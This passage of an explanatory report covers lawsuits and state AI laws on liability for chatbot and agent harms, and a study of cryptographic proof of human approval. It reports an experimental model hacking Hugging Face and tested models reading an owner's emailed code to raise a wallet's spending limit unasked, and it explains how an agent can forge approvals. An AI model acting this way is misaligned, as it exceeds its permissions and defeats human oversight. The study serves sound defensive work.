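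In response to this part of the claim, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not usually require people to prevent crimes by others, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, for example, California therapists have had to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company has far more users than a therapist has patients, and most alerts about rare crimes are false. Under a broad legal duty to warn, companies would therefore send police many reports about innocent people. They would send fewer if the duty covered only specific and imminent threats.

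OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, and the widow replied in October 2026 that this right cannot protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

If the court finds OpenAI negligent, the gunman's guilt may not reduce what the company owes. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court did not let careless businesses shift part of the blame to the criminal they had failed to guard against. OpenAI would probably argue that a chatbot is different because the company does not control where its users go, whereas a shop controls its premises.

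#### A criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be guilty as a principal, as if they had committed it themselves.

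ChatGPT is not a person, though, and answering a question is complicity only if the person who answers intends to help with the crime. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and intended, or a new theory of how a company can be guilty through its model. Uthmeier acknowledged his office was in "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. His office has demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats, and its policies on reporting crimes. OpenAI said it was not responsible for the shooting, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

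### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers, encouraged suicide and made children dependent on it. But none of the complaint's ten counts is for aiding and abetting. They all concern OpenAI's own conduct, which is easier to prove than a shared criminal purpose.

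| Legal basis | Counts | What Florida alleges | Where the user's part matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 4 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, including the collection of children's data | Least, because the state can prove a misleading promise without proving a later crime |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | Too little testing, unsafe design and missing warnings | Whether OpenAI should have foreseen what users did |
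| Strict product liability | 2 | A defective design and a failure to warn | Whether the use was one that OpenAI could foresee |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | A false claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Whether users relied on the claim |
| Public nuisance | 1 | Harm to public health and safety | Whether OpenAI's conduct or its users' conduct created the harm |

Florida argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. It also says that OpenAI had to warn of dangers even when people used ChatGPT in ways it did not intend. If a court accepts that argument, a developer could not avoid responsibility just by showing that a user had misused the product.

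The state wants damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of its consumer law. A breach is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is far easier to prove than the intent required for a murder conviction. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI's arguments in the shooting case suggest how it may defend itself.

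Kentucky was the first state to sue over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state sued Character Technologies earlier in the year, before Florida filed its suit.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, but also that it collected children's data without proper consent. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

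Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports that some demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

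OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists several, including parental permission for users under 18, reminders to take breaks, and limits on content about self-harm and violence. OpenAI also wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Some or all of the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

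Most of these allegations describe ChatGPT harming or misleading a user. Few describe a user and a model together harming a stranger, as in a scam or an intrusion. Winning these cases would therefore establish relatively little about a developer's liability to fraud victims, although the claims about violence come closer.

The suits also cover a case in which OpenAI was both developer and user, so the difficult division of responsibility between the two does not arise. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's suit has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking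 agents'* (2026), OpenAI has said that it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

### The defence that the user broke the rules

A developer can ban a customer under its terms of use, and OpenAI has also tried to use its terms as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT guided him towards his death and offered to help with a suicide note.

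OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company argued the teenager had broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT pointed him to support resources more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. PC Gamer quotes the company blaming his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

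The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

The defence has some force where a user lied to get past a safeguard, because the developer had less reason to expect harm. It is weaker as an argument that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, since a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that OpenAI expected some people to try. Repeated warnings show that the model directed the user towards help, but also that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

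The defence would be weaker still against strangers such as the laptop buyers, who never agreed to the developer's terms and so cannot be at fault for the dealer's breach. The breach could help the developer argue that the dealer deserves most of the blame, or recover money from him afterwards under a contract like OpenAI's terms for biology customers. The buyers' own conduct would matter only if they had been careless.

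### What the new AI laws require in advance

Lawsuits deal with harm after it happens, but the EU and several American states have also passed laws that give AI companies duties before any harm occurs. None of these laws has a special rule for harm that a user and a model do together, though some of their definitions include it and others leave much of it out.

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or models, from deployers, who use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, while deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent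 people to oversee the system.

The laptop dealer is a deployer, but selling laptops isn't a high-risk use, so the Act adds little to ordinary fraud law. The Act comes closest to addressing hybrid actors in its rules for general-purpose models. A code of practice that helps companies comply lists cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons among the risks they must assess, and people would usually play a part in both kinds of risk.

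California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable models) to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute to such harm is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the definition covers a person and a model working together.

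For cyberattacks and crimes such as theft and extortion, however, the definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion theft would fit if a model carried it out by itself, but might not if a person supervised each step. GTG-20006, the espionage group whose members chose every target, would probably fall outside this part of the definition however much damage it did. The legislature seems to have had models outside human control in mind, but the rule leaves out many of the most capable hybrid actors.

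New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers large frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, included a test for harm caused by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's action was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test is sensible when a person and a model act together, because it allows both the person and the developer to be responsible without making the developer answer for everything its customers do.

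Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | Duties for deployers | Harm done with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, mostly for high-risk systems | Included in risk assessments |
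| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None for ordinary customers | Help with weapons included; supervised cyberattacks and theft probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None for ordinary customers | No separate rule that makes developer and user share the cost |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | None for ordinary customers | No separate rule that makes developer and user share the cost |

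Victims receive no money under these laws. Regulators and state officials enforce them, mainly through fines, which in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation. The laws could still help victims indirectly. If a company publishes a promise to test its agents for fraud and doesn't keep it, the promise is useful evidence in a negligence or consumer protection case.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does deal with compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Someone injured by a defective agent and a careless user could therefore claim the full amount from the manufacturer. But the directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help the laptop buyers either.

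### Proving that a person approved

Dividing responsibility fairly is of little use if nobody can find out what the person did. In the laptop example, suppose 40% of the dealers who might leave such a log knew about the false claim. The log doesn't raise that figure, because an innocent dealer would leave the same one. The buyers could not prove knowledge in a civil case, where they must show that the dealer more likely than not knew. Now suppose they find that the dealer muted customers' complaints about batteries, and that a dealer who knew would be four times as likely to do this as one who didn't. The odds that he knew rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of about 73%. That might be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction.

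A record of human approval could be stronger evidence, but many current approval systems cannot provide one. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, tested a digital wallet from the company Circle that lets an agent spend up to a daily limit. Raising the limit requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave ten models access to the wallet and the owner's email, and asked them to pay three invoices that together exceeded the limit. Each model made 20 attempts.

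Nobody told the models to raise the limit, but nine of the ten did so at least once by reading the code from the inbox. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never tried; it paid what it could and reported the remaining invoices. Each time a model raised the limit, Circle's records would have shown a correct code from the owner's account, although no person had approved the increase. Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to that inbox.

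A user can also tell the opposite lie, approving a dishonest payment and later saying that the agent stole the code. Breckenridge and colleagues consider a person who colludes with an agent in this way to get round the requirement for human oversight, then blames it for the damage. When approval depends on an emailed code, the service cannot tell this person from an innocent victim of a misbehaving agent.

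#### What the protocol certifies

The researchers propose an "inalienable human-in-the-loop" protocol, or I-HITL. It produces a proof, π, that a person approved a message *m*, such as "raise the daily limit to $500". The service checks the proof with a verification key, *vk*. The protocol is secure if

Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1 only when the person saw *m* and approved it.

It must also accept every genuine approval, since a system that rejected everything would otherwise count as secure.

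Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet both conditions if the person can reach the service only through a computer that the agent controls. The agent can read everything the person sees and change everything the person sends. It can therefore work out what an approval would look like and send one itself, and the service would receive the same message as if the person had approved.

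The solution is a device outside the agent's control. The person and the device need a link that the agent cannot fake. For example, the device might show the person a secret code that the agent cannot read, or have an input that the agent cannot operate. The device also needs a protected link to the service, so that the agent cannot pretend to be the device.

If a colluding user can copy the secret key out of the device and give it to the agent, a valid proof no longer shows who gave approval. A weak protocol works only with an honest user, while a strong one also works when the user tries to hand over approval. A strong protocol needs a key that nobody can extract, and evidence of this from the device's maker.

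| Method of approval | Proof against a misbehaving agent | Proof against a colluding user |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | No | No |
| Authenticator or push-approval app | No | No |
| Ordinary security key | No | No |
| Hardware wallet with a key the owner can copy | Yes | No |
| Hardware wallet with a key nobody can copy | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes | Yes |

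The security key fails because it has no screen. A touch shows that someone agreed to something, but the agent may have shown them a different request on the computer from the one they were approving, so the key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak doesn't prove what its owner approved. For hardware wallets, the table shows what the devices could support with purpose-built software.

Countersign runs on an ordinary phone. The service sends the app a request, and the app displays the exact text. When the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, a key in the phone's secure hardware signs that text. Google or Apple vouches for the app and the key, so the service can check that the app is real.

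If a marketplace required this for every listing, the laptop dealer would have to approve the words "new battery" on his phone, so he could no longer say the agent had published them without his approval. The approval would not prove he knew the batteries were old, but because he owned the laptops, he would find it hard to deny knowing.

#### What an approval leaves open

The certificate covers one message, not the plan behind it. The service decides which actions need approval, and splitting a fraud into smaller tasks could get it approved piece by piece. The dealer's original instruction to do "whatever it takes" would have no certificate, because he gave it to the agent, not the marketplace.

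The proof doesn't identify the person with certainty either. The user could hand an enrolled phone to someone else, unless the service also verifies whose fingerprint or face it is. The phone could also be compromised. The service cannot check whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions on an iPhone's operating system, so it has to assume that nobody has. Apple and Google vouch for a phone's state only at certain times, so an attacker who takes control later may go unnoticed.

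More importantly, the protocol cannot show whether the person read or understood the request, a question Breckenridge and colleagues exclude from their analysis. An employee who must approve 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and may approve them all without much thought. A signed record of every approval would then make it easier to blame the employee for a system that no one could properly supervise, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". I-HITL records can be used to refute a dishonest claim that the agent acted alone, but a court should also ask how much time, information and power to refuse the person had when they approved the action.

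The protocol also depends on an honest service that requires approval before it acts. A bank or marketplace could provide such a service. GTG-1002's operators sent their approvals to their own attack software, and they had no reason to make that software keep proof of what they approved.
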